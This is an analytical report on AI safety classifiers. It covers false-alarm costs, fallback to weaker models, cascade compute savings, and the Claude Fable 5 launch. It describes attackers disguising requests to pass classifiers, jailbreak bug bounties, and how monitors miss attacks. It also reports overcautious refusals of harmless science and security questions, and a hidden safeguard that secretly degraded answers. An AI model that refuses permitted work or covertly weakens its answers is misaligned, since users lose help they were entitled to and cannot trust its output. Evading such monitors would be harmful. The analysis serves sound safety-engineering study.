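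The weights also involve assumptions about which users it is acceptable to interrupt. With misses weighted 5, the probe flagged harmless security questions nearly ten times as often as ordinary prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to do the same job, flagged 14.1% of the security questions and 0.3% of the ordinary prompts. Whether a weight of 2 is too low for the security questions depends on how common they are. Under these weights, a wrongful flag on a security question counts about four times as much as one on an ordinary prompt if security questions make up 1% of harmless traffic, but only about a third as much if they make up 10%.

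The weight of 2 had no effect on the thresholds. Kramár and colleagues set them using validation data that contained ordinary prompts and short attacks but no harmless security questions. They used the weight only later, to compare the finished checkers on test data. A developer who wants to protect security professionals from false alarms should include harmless security questions in the data used to set the threshold.

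The weights also treat all missed attacks within a dataset as equally bad. One of the examples is a request for SQL injection instructions, a way of attacking databases that any security course covers. Missing that request does much less damage than missing one for an attack that only a frontier model could devise. To account for the difference, a developer would need to grade the attacks by severity before weighting the misses.

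### Long sessions and unlucky professions

A false-alarm rate per exchange understates how often a regular user meets a false alarm. If each harmless request independently has a probability f of being flagged, the probability of at least one false alarm in n requests is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.05% per request, the chance of at least one false alarm is 0.5% in a chat of ten requests and about 9.5% in a session of 200. At 0.38%, the chances are 3.7% and 53%. A person asking questions seldom sends 200 requests in one session, but an AI agent working through a programming task easily can. A false alarm can also do more damage to the agent's work, because it may interrupt a long job.

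In practice, false alarms are correlated. Checkers flag harmless text that resembles harmful text, and much of this harmless text comes from people whose work shares vocabulary with weapons or hacking. If a checker misjudges a toxicologist's first nine questions of the day, it will probably misjudge a similar tenth. A checker that reads the whole conversation may also keep raising alarms over a suspicious passage from an hour earlier.

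Clustering leaves the average number of false alarms unchanged but concentrates them on fewer people. At a false alarm rate of 0.05%, a session of 200 requests has 0.1 false alarms on average. If false alarms arrive in groups of five, only about 2% of these sessions have any, but each of those has five. The 9.5% figure therefore overstates how many sessions the checker disrupts, but the disruption in each affected session is worse than that figure implies.

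If biologists and security professionals send 1% of the example service's traffic and receive 80% of its 5,000 daily false alarms, their false-alarm rate is 4%. A member of this group who sends 20 requests a day has a 56% chance of at least one false alarm that day, assuming the alarms are otherwise independent. For everyone else, the rate is 0.01%, and the chance for someone sending 20 requests a day is about 0.2%. The service could truthfully advertise an overall false-alarm rate of 0.05% even though some users would find the product close to unusable.

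Independent tests of Claude Fable 5 by Vals AI in June 2026 found this kind of concentration, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Vals AI scored the model twice, first letting Claude Opus 4.8 answer the questions that Fable's classifiers had blocked, then counting those questions as failures. The overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, moving the model from second place to 94th.

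Rates also varied from one test to another. Another firm, Artificial Analysis, saw Opus 4.8 take over on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents, the figure was about 35%. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These figures are not false-alarm rates for ordinary users, because benchmark questions are harder and more technical than most people's requests, and Anthropic meant to block many of them. But they do show that an average over all topics is a poor guide to how often the safeguards will affect a biologist.

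### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that it knew would stop many harmless requests. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it had tuned them conservatively to release the model safely and quickly. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. They flagged most requests about biology or chemistry, and all flagged requests went to Opus 4.8. The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

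Anthropic said it set a much larger safety margin than in any previous launch, deliberately accepting more false alarms. A request had to look very clearly safe to get through. This agrees with the cost rule, under which an operator who considers a missed harmful exchange 400 times as bad as a false alarm should stop an exchange even if it is 99.7% likely to be harmless.

The margin also guards against attackers who disguise their requests. The cost rule takes the probability of harm as given, but an attacker words the request to make that probability look low. If the boundary is set well within the range of harmless requests, a trick that gets a request just past it produces only material that was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic considered the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June to be minor ones of this kind.

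In July, Anthropic published a list of the security work it meant to block. It forbade ransomware and other malware outright. It also blocked penetration testing (attacking a client's systems with permission, to find their weaknesses) until it had better ways to limit access to trusted users. It intended to allow debugging, installing patches and analysing logs. Low-risk work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, fell in between. Anthropic expected to allow many of these requests but acknowledged that it still blocked "a large fraction".

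Under this policy, blocking a penetration tester or a vaccine researcher's virology question does not count as a false alarm. A company can therefore report fewer false positives by its own definition while many legitimate users notice no improvement.

### What users complained about

Some of the early flags were plainly mistakes. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts that when a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch, the system switched to the weaker model. The same question got a normal answer a day later.

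Security professionals objected that the classifiers reacted to basic terms from their work. *Anthropic splits Claude Fable 5 amid cyber risk fears* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Varin Khera of the security company SECStrike.ai, who found that terms such as "CVE", the label for a publicly catalogued software flaw, often triggered the fallback. Khera complained that the system locked defenders out "precisely when their work demands it most".

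Anthropic's 5% figure was a ceiling on the share of sessions with a fallback, and The Hacker News pointed out that it included correct fallbacks. Khera took it to be a false-positive rate of roughly 5%, and said that the rate in his company's tests was significantly higher. The rate per request could also be very different from the rate per session. If every session had 20 requests and flags were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. With 200 requests per session, it would be about 0.026%. If the flags clustered in a few very long sessions, the share of requests flagged could even exceed 5%.

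Anthropic's figure and Khera's experience can both be right, because his company tested security prompts while Anthropic averaged over all its customers, including those who never ask about security. A security company deciding whether to buy the model would need the rate for its own kind of work.

The complaints had commercial consequences too. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). When a developer leaves for a model with weaker safeguards, Anthropic's checkers also can no longer screen its traffic. A calculation that counts only the time users waste on wrongful flags omits both effects.

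### Was the margin too wide?

Anthropic first justified the wide margin by pointing to what the model could do. In one test, Mythos 5, the less restricted version, had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models without being trained for the task. Doctors use this virus to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons, and was no longer certain that this was enough.

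The company also argued that the text of a request often doesn't show whether its purpose is good or bad. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. In its August account, Anthropic added that sophisticated attackers exploit this by making dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. If harmful and harmless requests can look identical, even a perfect text classifier will have to block some harmless requests or allow some harmful ones.

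Anthropic's most practical argument was that developing more precise classifiers first would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including the large majority whose sessions never triggered a fallback. During that delay, biologists would have had no access to Fable, and the most capable Anthropic model available to them would have been Opus 4.8. Those whose questions were sent to Opus 4.8 after the release were therefore hardly worse off, apart from the interruption, than if the company had waited.

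Some critics doubted that blocking these requests prevented much harm. Charles Guillemet, the chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, told Mitchell that attackers had had equivalent capabilities for months and that even lazy adversaries could get past such safeguards. If attackers already had these capabilities, C_miss is lower than Anthropic assumed. If the safeguards are that easy to evade, recall is poor for attackers' requests, and ordinary users face false alarms for very little reduction in harm.

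The evidence from the launch goes against the second claim. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5 in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, and one of Anthropic's partners got no harmful help with cyberattacks from single requests, even with 30 publicly known techniques. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test, so an attack might have succeeded, though it would probably have taken determined effort.

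Guillemet's first claim is harder to dismiss. When Anthropic examined the June report of a bypass, it found that several weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities. Blocking such information gains little, since an attacker can get it elsewhere. But the argument doesn't cover abilities that only the newest models have, or biology, where Anthropic's tests suggested that the new model went beyond existing tools.

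In cybersecurity, counting only the time that false alarms waste understates their harm. If a false alarm keeps a defender from finding or fixing a vulnerability, an attacker may exploit that vulnerability and cause the kind of harm the checker is meant to prevent. Anthropic accepts much of this argument and has endorsed the security community's view that defenders gain more than attackers when researchers find vulnerabilities and disclose them responsibly.

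The case for the wide margin is strongest in subjects such as virology, where a miss could be catastrophic and the purpose of a request is hard to judge. It is much weaker for routine security work. No plausible weighting of misses against false alarms justifies blocking a question about what protein is, because a textbook answer does not help an attacker. Such flags resulted from releasing the model with an imprecise classifier, and they should be weighed against the delay that Anthropic wanted to avoid.

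### Fewer fallbacks, and an unreported miss rate

Two months after the launch, Anthropic announced that it had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. With advice from internal and outside experts, it had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier on new data. Users could now get help with laboratory results, symptoms and school biology. Requests on dual-use subjects, such as molecular design, still went to a weaker model.

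An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, which lets more harmful exchanges through, or by training a checker that better separates harmful exchanges from harmless ones, which doesn't necessarily do so. Anthropic described doing both, with a new boundary that allowed more of the requests previously within the safety margin and a classifier that was better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. How much this reduced safety depends on how much each change contributed.

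The August post doesn't answer that question, because it gives no miss rate. Anthropic wrote only that it had checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. Even a large drop in fallbacks doesn't show whether recall stayed the same or fell seriously, because the number of flags depends almost entirely on harmless traffic. If the better checker in the example stopped catching harmful exchanges altogether, its daily flags would fall from 5,095 to 5,000, a drop of less than 2%.

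Two sources also use the 85% figure for different quantities. The August post applied it to biology-related fallbacks in general, whereas Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The second description fits better with who benefited, since patients and students got their answers while professional researchers still got the fallback.

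The September release also cut cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, by about 60%. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write programs that exploit them. Such a change can help defenders, but it doesn't show that the classifier became more accurate.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that the company kept a wider safety margin than it had for earlier models because the new model was better at hacking. The classifiers raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but they were still more likely to trigger than those of the less capable Opus 5. This fits the cost rule, since a miss does more harm when the generator is more capable.

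Anthropic mainly reduces false alarms for professionals by verifying who they are. Vetting lowers the base rate of harmful requests, so the vetted group can have a different threshold. If harmful requests are ten times rarer among verified researchers, the same suspicious text from one of them is about a tenth as likely to be harmful, and the cost rule clears many requests that it would otherwise stop. However, anyone who steals or misuses a verified account also faces weaker checks, and researchers without access still face the public threshold. In September, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. By November, when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared, the company had expanded its verification programmes for biology and cybersecurity, but Fable kept its strong safeguards in both fields.

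## Deciding what happens when the checker fires

A threshold determines which exchanges the system flags, but the operator still has to decide what happens after a flag. That decision largely sets C_false, the loss from a wrongful flag.

| Response | What a false alarm costs the user | What a correct flag prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The whole answer, plus the time spent rewording the request or looking elsewhere | All of the harmful text, if the refusal comes before any output |
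| Stop midway | The rest of the answer, and often the use of the first part | Only what the user has not yet seen |
| Write a new answer | A delay, and perhaps a vaguer answer | The harmful details, if the new draft leaves them out |
| Hand over to a weaker model | The difference in quality between the two models | Any help that the weaker model can't or won't give |
| Restrict the account | Use of the product, possibly for weeks | Later attempts too, until the attacker opens another account |
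| Send to human review | Some privacy, and a long wait if the system holds the answer back | Repeat attempts, and the current one if the system holds the answer back |

A new answer needs its own check, because the generator writes it from the same prompt.

Restricting an account or asking a person to review the exchange makes little sense for a single flag. The better checker in the last section's example wrongly flagged 5,000 exchanges a day and correctly flagged 95. At two minutes each, reviewing them all would take 170 hours a day, or 21 people working full time. If a checker wrongly flags 4% of a biologist's requests, and the biologist sends 20 a day, that adds up to about 16 wrongful flags in 20 working days. A rule that suspended accounts after ten flags a month would therefore suspend many innocent biologists.

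Anthropic uses human reviewers and stored records mainly to find patterns. In its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it required 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to identify false alarms.

### Why a milder response allows a lower threshold

Let c be the cost of a response to a harmless user, and s the share of C_miss that the response prevents when the exchange is harmful. Responding is cheaper than doing nothing when

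(1 − p) × c < p × s × C_miss.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a miss costs $2,000. A refusal costs a harmless user $5 and prevents all of the harm, while a fallback costs the user $0.50 and prevents 90% of it. A refusal is then worthwhile when the odds of harm are higher than 1 to 400, and a fallback when they are higher than 1 to 3,600.

If lowering the threshold would add 1,000 wrongful flags and one correct flag a day, an operator that refuses when the checker fires would impose $5,000 of costs on users to prevent $2,000 of harm. An operator that uses a fallback instead would impose $500 of costs to prevent $1,800 of harm, so the lower threshold would be worthwhile.

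The fallback still lets through $200 of harm per harmful exchange. Refusing costs each harmless user $4.50 more than the fallback does, which is worth it once the probability of harm exceeds about 2.2%. The cheapest policy therefore releases answers when the probability of harm is below about 0.03%, hands requests to the fallback between 0.03% and 2.2%, and refuses above that.

Falling back to a weaker model prevents much less harm if that model is nearly as capable and its safeguards are no stricter. Anthropic therefore decides how to handle a flagged request based on the model and the subject. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 may pass risky cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 but outright blocks attempts to extract its internal reasoning. Opus 5 has no fallback for biology, where its safeguards are similar to those of Opus 4.8.

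### How the Fable 5 fallback works

Fable's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memory. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* states that material the user never typed can trigger a fallback. In Claude Code, the first request of a session can trigger one because it includes project notes and the status of the user's files. Anthropic's *Model configuration* warns that security or biology material in a repository may be enough to trigger a fallback.

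In Anthropic's own apps, fallback is automatic by default, and users see a notice when it happens. A program that calls Fable through the API gets no fallback unless its developer sets one up. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the API instead returns a successful response with "refusal" as the reason the output stopped, usually with a category such as cybersecurity or biology, so monitoring that counts only errors will miss it. Anthropic advises developers to count refusals and fallback answers separately and to set an alert for any gap between the two.

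Sending the request to Fable again usually produces another refusal, because the flagged material is still in the conversation. With one added setting, the API retries on the model Anthropic recommends for the category, which is Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity. If the block comes before any output, the user waits a little longer for the weaker model's answer. If it comes partway through a streamed answer, the weaker model continues from the text already written. If the program requested the whole answer at once, the API discards any partial text and the weaker model starts over.

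For about an hour afterwards, the API normally sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the weaker model. If that model is overloaded, the refusal stands, so a developer who reserves too little capacity for fallbacks will see more refusals at busy times.

Anthropic has changed the billing since launch. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, told developers that a block before any output was free. By September, Anthropic was charging for such blocks when they concerned biology, frontier AI development or the extraction of reasoning. It said that charging would disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards, and that these categories had few false alarms. Cybersecurity blocks before any output remained free. In every category, if a block comes partway through the output, the user pays for the input and the output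 so far, and pays separately for the weaker model's answer.

Switching models could also make a long conversation expensive to reread, because each model keeps its own cache of the text it has processed, and creating a cache costs much more than reading from one. Opus 4.8 costs $5 per million input tokens, half of Fable's launch price (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Caching a 100,000-token conversation for Opus would normally cost 1.25 times that rate, or 62.5 cents. If Fable has already cached the conversation, Anthropic charges a tenth of the base rate instead, or 5 cents. Developers who write their own retry get this discount only if they claim it within five minutes and resend the prompt unchanged, according to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*.

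### When a long job changes model midway

After a fallback from Fable to Opus, a Claude Code session stays on Opus, the weaker model, until the user switches back. The API drops Fable's stored reasoning because Opus can't read it, and the program has to discard any tool call that Fable requested but didn't complete. Opus still has the earlier text and results, but it loses any part of the plan that was only in Fable's reasoning.

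A biology job can continue after one flag but fail at the next. The first flag moves it from Fable to Opus 5, which has its own biology classifiers and no fallback for them. If those classifiers flag a later request, that request is refused.

Large jobs often use subagents, which are separate model sessions that each do part of the work. Only the subagent whose request triggers the classifier switches models, so the final result may combine work from Fable and Opus. If the user has chosen to approve every switch, a flagged subagent fails instead, and the main session must handle the unfinished task. An unattended run with this setting ends its turn with a refusal.

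LatchBio, a company that makes software for analysing biological data, found that the refusal rate also depends on the program that runs the model. On one of its benchmarks, Fable 5.1 refused 16.8% of the time in Claude Code and 49.3% in another program, Pi. Developers should therefore measure refusals in the program that will run the job.

### What fallback did to benchmark scores

In June 2026, independent testers had to decide whether Fable 5's score should include answers from Opus 4.8, which took over when Fable's safeguards blocked a question. Artificial Analysis included them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, Fable scored 53% with Opus answering the 9% of questions that were blocked. Opus alone scored about 46% on the exam. If it did equally well on the blocked questions, it contributed about four of the 53 points, and Fable would still have come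 first without them.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) also used Opus as the fallback. Fable's drop from 93.18% to 55.56% on GPQA Diamond came entirely from counting those fallbacks as failures. Counting a fallback as a failure lowers the score only if Opus answered correctly, so the classifiers must have blocked at least 38% of the questions. If Opus got 93% of the blocked questions right, they blocked about 40%, and Fable got about 93% of the remaining questions right. The lower score is therefore a poor measure of Fable's knowledge of science, but it does show what a developer would get without a fallback.

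According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the pass rate on Agents' Last Exam was 22.8% for tasks that Fable completed alone, 17.6% for tasks that Opus took over partway through, and 22.0% overall. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 23.8% on the tasks that Fable completed alone and 24.0% overall, so those tasks were probably not much easier than the rest. This makes it more likely that the handover itself lowered the pass rate. However, Fable refused about 35% of the tasks, which should have made the combined rate 21.0% rather than 22.0%, so the published figures probably cover slightly different sets of tasks.

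Counting every task that involved a fallback as a failure can be too harsh, because Fable may have done most of the work. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that fallback models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks on SRE Bench. The score was 22.90% with the results of those tasks counted as they stood and 10.69% with them counted as failures. These percentages imply that Fable 5.1 passed 28 of the 67 tasks it completed alone (42%) and that 32 of the 195 assisted tasks passed (16%). The assisted tasks may also have been harder, so the handover doesn't necessarily explain the whole difference.

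A stricter classifier can also hurt ordinary work. Mercor, a company that tests models on professional tasks, retested Fable 5 after Anthropic restored access to the model with a new cybersecurity classifier. The model's score for diagnosing faults in running software fell from 69.67% to 50.33%, but its score for connecting software systems fell only from 61.33% to 59.33%.

Testers can report both kinds of score only if they know which model answered. In June, Claude Code recorded a switch between models in a separate log entry, so testers had to search the logs for it. The UK AI Security Institute's testing software now records which model gave each answer, according to the institute's *Fallbacks*.

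### The dispute over hidden interventions

Anthropic's launch post listed three areas in which Fable would fall back to Opus, and promised to tell users whenever this happened. A fourth safeguard appeared only in the 319-page system card. When users asked for help developing frontier language models, such as building the systems used to train them, Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would secretly make the answers less effective. It could do this by altering the prompt, steering the model's activations or applying a small amount of extra training.

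*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would be affected. The true share may be lower, since AI developers are probably heavy users.

Anthropic imposed the restriction out of concern that Fable could speed up the work of other AI developers whose safeguards might be weaker. It explained the secrecy only after the protests, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust takes time. By hiding the safeguard, Anthropic could make it narrower and release the model quickly with very few false alarms.

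Critics replied that users could no longer assume a poor answer was the model's best attempt. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) describes training a small ranking model for a travel app. If Fable gave bad advice about that model, Ready would not be able to tell whether Fable had made a mistake, the problem was unsolvable or Anthropic had intervened. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the policy "secret sabotage".

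The critics' argument is strong because false alarms do more harm when the intervention is hidden. A user who gets a refusal can look for help elsewhere, but one who gets a secretly weakened answer may spend days building on it. Users also can't report false alarms they can't see, which makes it harder for Anthropic to correct them. And anyone who works on machine learning has reason to doubt every poor answer, even if Anthropic never intervenes in their work. The cost rule leaves out this last harm because it counts only flagged exchanges.

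Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day of the launch and apologised. It said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. One reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reported being switched to Opus while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The reader said the work was still good and that they wouldn't have noticed the switch if they hadn't been told.

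By September, Anthropic listed frontier AI development among the categories with its lowest false-alarm rates. If that is right, secrecy was not needed for precision, although it may have allowed an earlier release.

After Anthropic made the safeguard visible, critics continued to question whether it should restrict this work at all. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for frontier research while hindering others, which would increase its power over them. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction.

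Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* proposes that AI companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that degrade or alter answers in selected cases. Outsiders would struggle to detect breaches, so the proposal relies partly on employees to report them.

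## Arranging the stages: computing cost and lost detections

A false alarm at the first stage of a cascade uses only a little extra computing, because it leads to a second check rather than a refusal. The operator has to decide how much computing to use on false alarms, and which checker's result to follow when the two disagree.

### When a first stage pays for itself

Let c₁ be the average cost of running the first checker on an exchange, c₂ the average cost of running the second, and e the escalation rate. Every exchange goes through the first checker and a share e of them also goes through the second, so the average cost per exchange is

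c₁ + e × c₂.

Without a first stage, the second checker would have to read everything, at a cost of c₂. The first stage therefore saves money when c₁ + e × c₂ < c₂, which rearranges to

e < 1 − c₁/c₂.

A first checker that costs a tenth as much as the second lowers the total cost if it escalates less than 90% of traffic, and one that costs half as much does so if it escalates less than 50%. Most first stages meet this condition easily, but a large saving is harder to get because the total can never fall below the first checker's own cost, c₁. If the first checker costs a third as much as the second, the cascade will always cost at least a third as much as running the second checker on all traffic, even if it escalates almost nothing.

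Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, derive the same condition for systems that try a cheap model on every question and call an expensive one only when the cheap answer looks poor. They also show that such estimates can be far off when the expensive model gets the longest requests. In one of their examples, sending 2% of requests to a model that charges 25 times as much per token would cut costs about 17-fold if all requests were the same length, but only about 1.5-fold if those 2% were 100 times as long as the others.

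The same can happen with checkers. Suppose a first stage that uses almost no compute escalates 5% of exchanges, and these are three times as long as the average. The second checker then reads 15% of all the text, so the cascade cuts computation about sevenfold instead of twentyfold. An operator should therefore measure e as a share of the work the second checker would do if it read every exchange, not as a share of exchanges.

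With three stages, the cost becomes c₁ + e₁ × c₂ + e₁ × e₂ × c₃, where e₂ is the share of exchanges reaching the second checker that it passes to the third. To find out whether a stage is worth having, the operator now has to calculate the whole cascade's cost with and without it, because comparing the stage only with the next one can give the wrong answer. Elbakoury and colleagues take three stages that cost 1, 2 and 100 units. The cheapest settles only 10% of cases, although by the two-stage condition it would need to settle more than half. But the middle stage can't settle those cases, so without the cheapest stage they would all go to the most expensive one. The average cost is 12.8 units with the cheapest stage and 22 without it.

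### Whose verdict counts

Suppose the first checker catches 99% of harmful exchanges and flags 10% of harmless ones. The second catches 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives and flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. The result depends on how the operator combines their verdicts.

| Rule | Recall | False-alarm rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act only if both flag | 94% | 0.05% | c₁ + 0.1 × c₂ |
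| Act if either flags | At least 99% | At least 10% | c₁ + 0.9 × c₂ |
| Ask the second only when the first is unsure | 94% to 96% | About 0.06% | c₁ + 0.1 × c₂ |

If both checkers must flag an exchange, recall is 0.99 × 0.95, or 94%, and the false-alarm rate is 0.10 × 0.005, or 0.05%. On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, the first checker escalates about a million harmless exchanges and 99 harmful ones. The second then flags 5,000 of the harmless exchanges and 94 of the harmful ones. A better second checker might catch five of the six missed exchanges, but it can't catch the sixth because the first checker didn't escalate it.

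*Exstill* (2026) describes lost detections as the trade-off for saving compute, since the strong classifier judges only what the lightweight screen flags. Some operators choose wider coverage instead. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool-using work in its public deployment for misaligned behaviour, even though this takes significant compute.

The second checker can also discard correct flags. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a cascade that looks for malicious tool calls by AI agents. A fast classifier took 4 milliseconds and caught every malicious call, but also flagged 16.35% of harmless ones. When a small language model reviewed the classifier's most serious flags, false alarms fell to 1.73% with no loss of recall, but the check took 520 milliseconds. An even smaller reviewer cleared two malicious calls, so the cascade caught fewer malicious calls than the classifier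 alone. The malicious calls were all copies of one payload, so the perfect recall is weak evidence about other attacks.

If either checker's flag is enough to stop an exchange, the second checker can catch what the first missed. But it then has to read everything the first passed, which removes nearly all of the saving in computing, and the false-alarm rates add instead of multiplying. With the thresholds in the example, the service would stop at least a million harmless exchanges a day. To bring the false-alarm rate back to 0.05%, each checker could contribute only about 0.025%, and the stricter thresholds would make each catch fewer attacks. If each then caught 80%, the pair would catch 96% with unrelated misses, but only 80% if both missed the same attacks. This rule suits two checkers that need little computing and make different mistakes.

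The remaining rule gives the first checker two thresholds. It releases exchanges that score below the lower one, stops those that score above the upper one, and passes on the rest. Suppose 40 of the 100 harmful exchanges and 1,000 harmless ones score above the upper threshold. If the second checker would have caught 38 of those 40, skipping it adds two catches and about 1,000 wrongful flags, or about 500 per extra catch. If it would have caught all 40, skipping it adds wrongful flags but no catches. The amount of computing hardly changes either way, because so few live exchanges score that high. The upper threshold is therefore worth having only if the first checker catches some attacks that the second would clear, or if the operator needs to stop attacks faster.

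### How much to escalate

When both checkers must flag an output, the first checker's threshold limits the cascade's recall. Halving the escalation rate halves the second checker's compute. But if this lowers the first checker's recall from 99% to 90%, the cascade's recall falls from 94% to 85.5%, and no improvement to the second checker can raise it above 90%.

The cost rule for thresholds also applies to escalation. When the operator decides whether to escalate an exchange, it has already paid for the first check. The benefit of escalating therefore has to cover the full cost of the next stage, not just the difference in price between the two stages, as Elbakoury and colleagues stress for their own systems.

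Suppose a second check costs one cent, a miss costs $2,000 and a wrongful refusal costs $5. If an exchange has probability p of being harmful, escalating it prevents 0.95 × p × $2,000 of harm on average. Escalation costs one cent in computing plus 0.5% of $5, or 2.5 cents, in wrongful refusals, so it is worthwhile when p is above about 1 in 54,000. The average on the example service is 1 in 100,000, so the operator should escalate any exchange at least about twice as likely to be harmful as the average. Even a free second check would lower the threshold only to about 1 in 76,000, because wrongful refusals cost more than computing.

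### How Anthropic cut its costs fortyfold

Cunningham and colleagues report how much computing four successive designs use, relative to Anthropic's original pair of classifiers. The flag rates come from live traffic, but at different times and with different generators.

| Design | Relative cost | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier that reads everything | 150 | 0.038% |
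| A small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| An activation probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The third design was Anthropic's first cascade of this kind. Its first stage was an internal model about a third of the size and cost of the second stage, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's internal red-teaming data, which meant escalating about 10% of traffic. If c₂ is 1, the formula gives a cost of 0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433. The first stage accounts for 77% of this, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

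The paper also reports that this system cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier, but only part of that saving came from staging. The single classifier was built on the older Claude Haiku 3.5, while the cascade used newer models and a more efficient inference pipeline. According to the paper, the updated second-stage classifier alone would have cut the cost threefold, from 150 to about 50. Adding the first stage reduced it further to 27.8, a factor of 1.8.

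The formula predicts a factor of 2.3, and it isn't clear why the real saving was smaller. Longer escalated exchanges can't be the whole explanation, because they would have raised the second stage's share of the compute above 23%. Some of the gap may come from rounding in the published figures or from overhead that the formula leaves out.

The first stage accounted for 77% of the cost, so even a free second stage would have reduced the total by less than a quarter. To save more, Anthropic had to make the first stage cheaper, and it already had a candidate. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had found that probes on the generator's activations did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the generator's size, with almost no extra computing. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), by another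 group, presents its design as the first to put activation probes in front of language-model monitors.

In the production design, a probe replaced the small classifier and escalated about 5.5% of traffic. The probe uses almost no compute, so the formula gives 0.055 × c₂. This is a 7.9-fold reduction from 0.433 × c₂, which matches the eightfold reduction in the paper. Most of the reduction came from removing the old first stage, which lowered relative compute from 27.8 to about 6.4. Escalating 5.5% of traffic instead of 10% then lowered it to 3.5.

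The reduction from 150 to 3.5 is about 43-fold, which the paper rounds to 40. Newer models and better engineering contributed a factor of 3, and staging with a probe contributed a factor of about 14. In the earlier cascade, most of the reduction came from changes other than staging. Developers who already use an efficient checker should expect only the gain from staging.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system adds roughly 1% more computing if it guards Claude Opus 4.0, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic measured the older one on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the same checker adds a smaller percentage when the generator is larger.

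Laboratory results suggested an even larger saving in computing. On recorded exchanges, a probe combined with the Haiku-based classifier outperformed that classifier alone while using a hundredth of the computing. Since the probe uses almost no computing, this implies that about 1% of exchanges were escalated to the classifier. Anthropic measured an escalation rate of 5.5% on live traffic, which means about 18 times less computing than running the classifier on every exchange. A developer who relied on the laboratory figure would have needed more than five times the planned computing for the second stage.

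The production system only partly follows the rule that both checkers must flag an exchange. The classifier still can't catch what the probe misses, but once the probe escalates an exchange, the system decides using a weighted average of the two checkers' scores. These scores are logits, the values the checkers compute before converting them into probabilities. If the probe gives an exchange a logit of 3 and the classifier gives it −1, the combined logit is 0.55 × 3 − 0.45 × 1 = 1.2, or a probability of about 77%. The system could stop this answer even though the classifier alone would have released it. If the probe gives 1 and the classifier −3, the combined logit is −0.8 and the system probably releases the answer.

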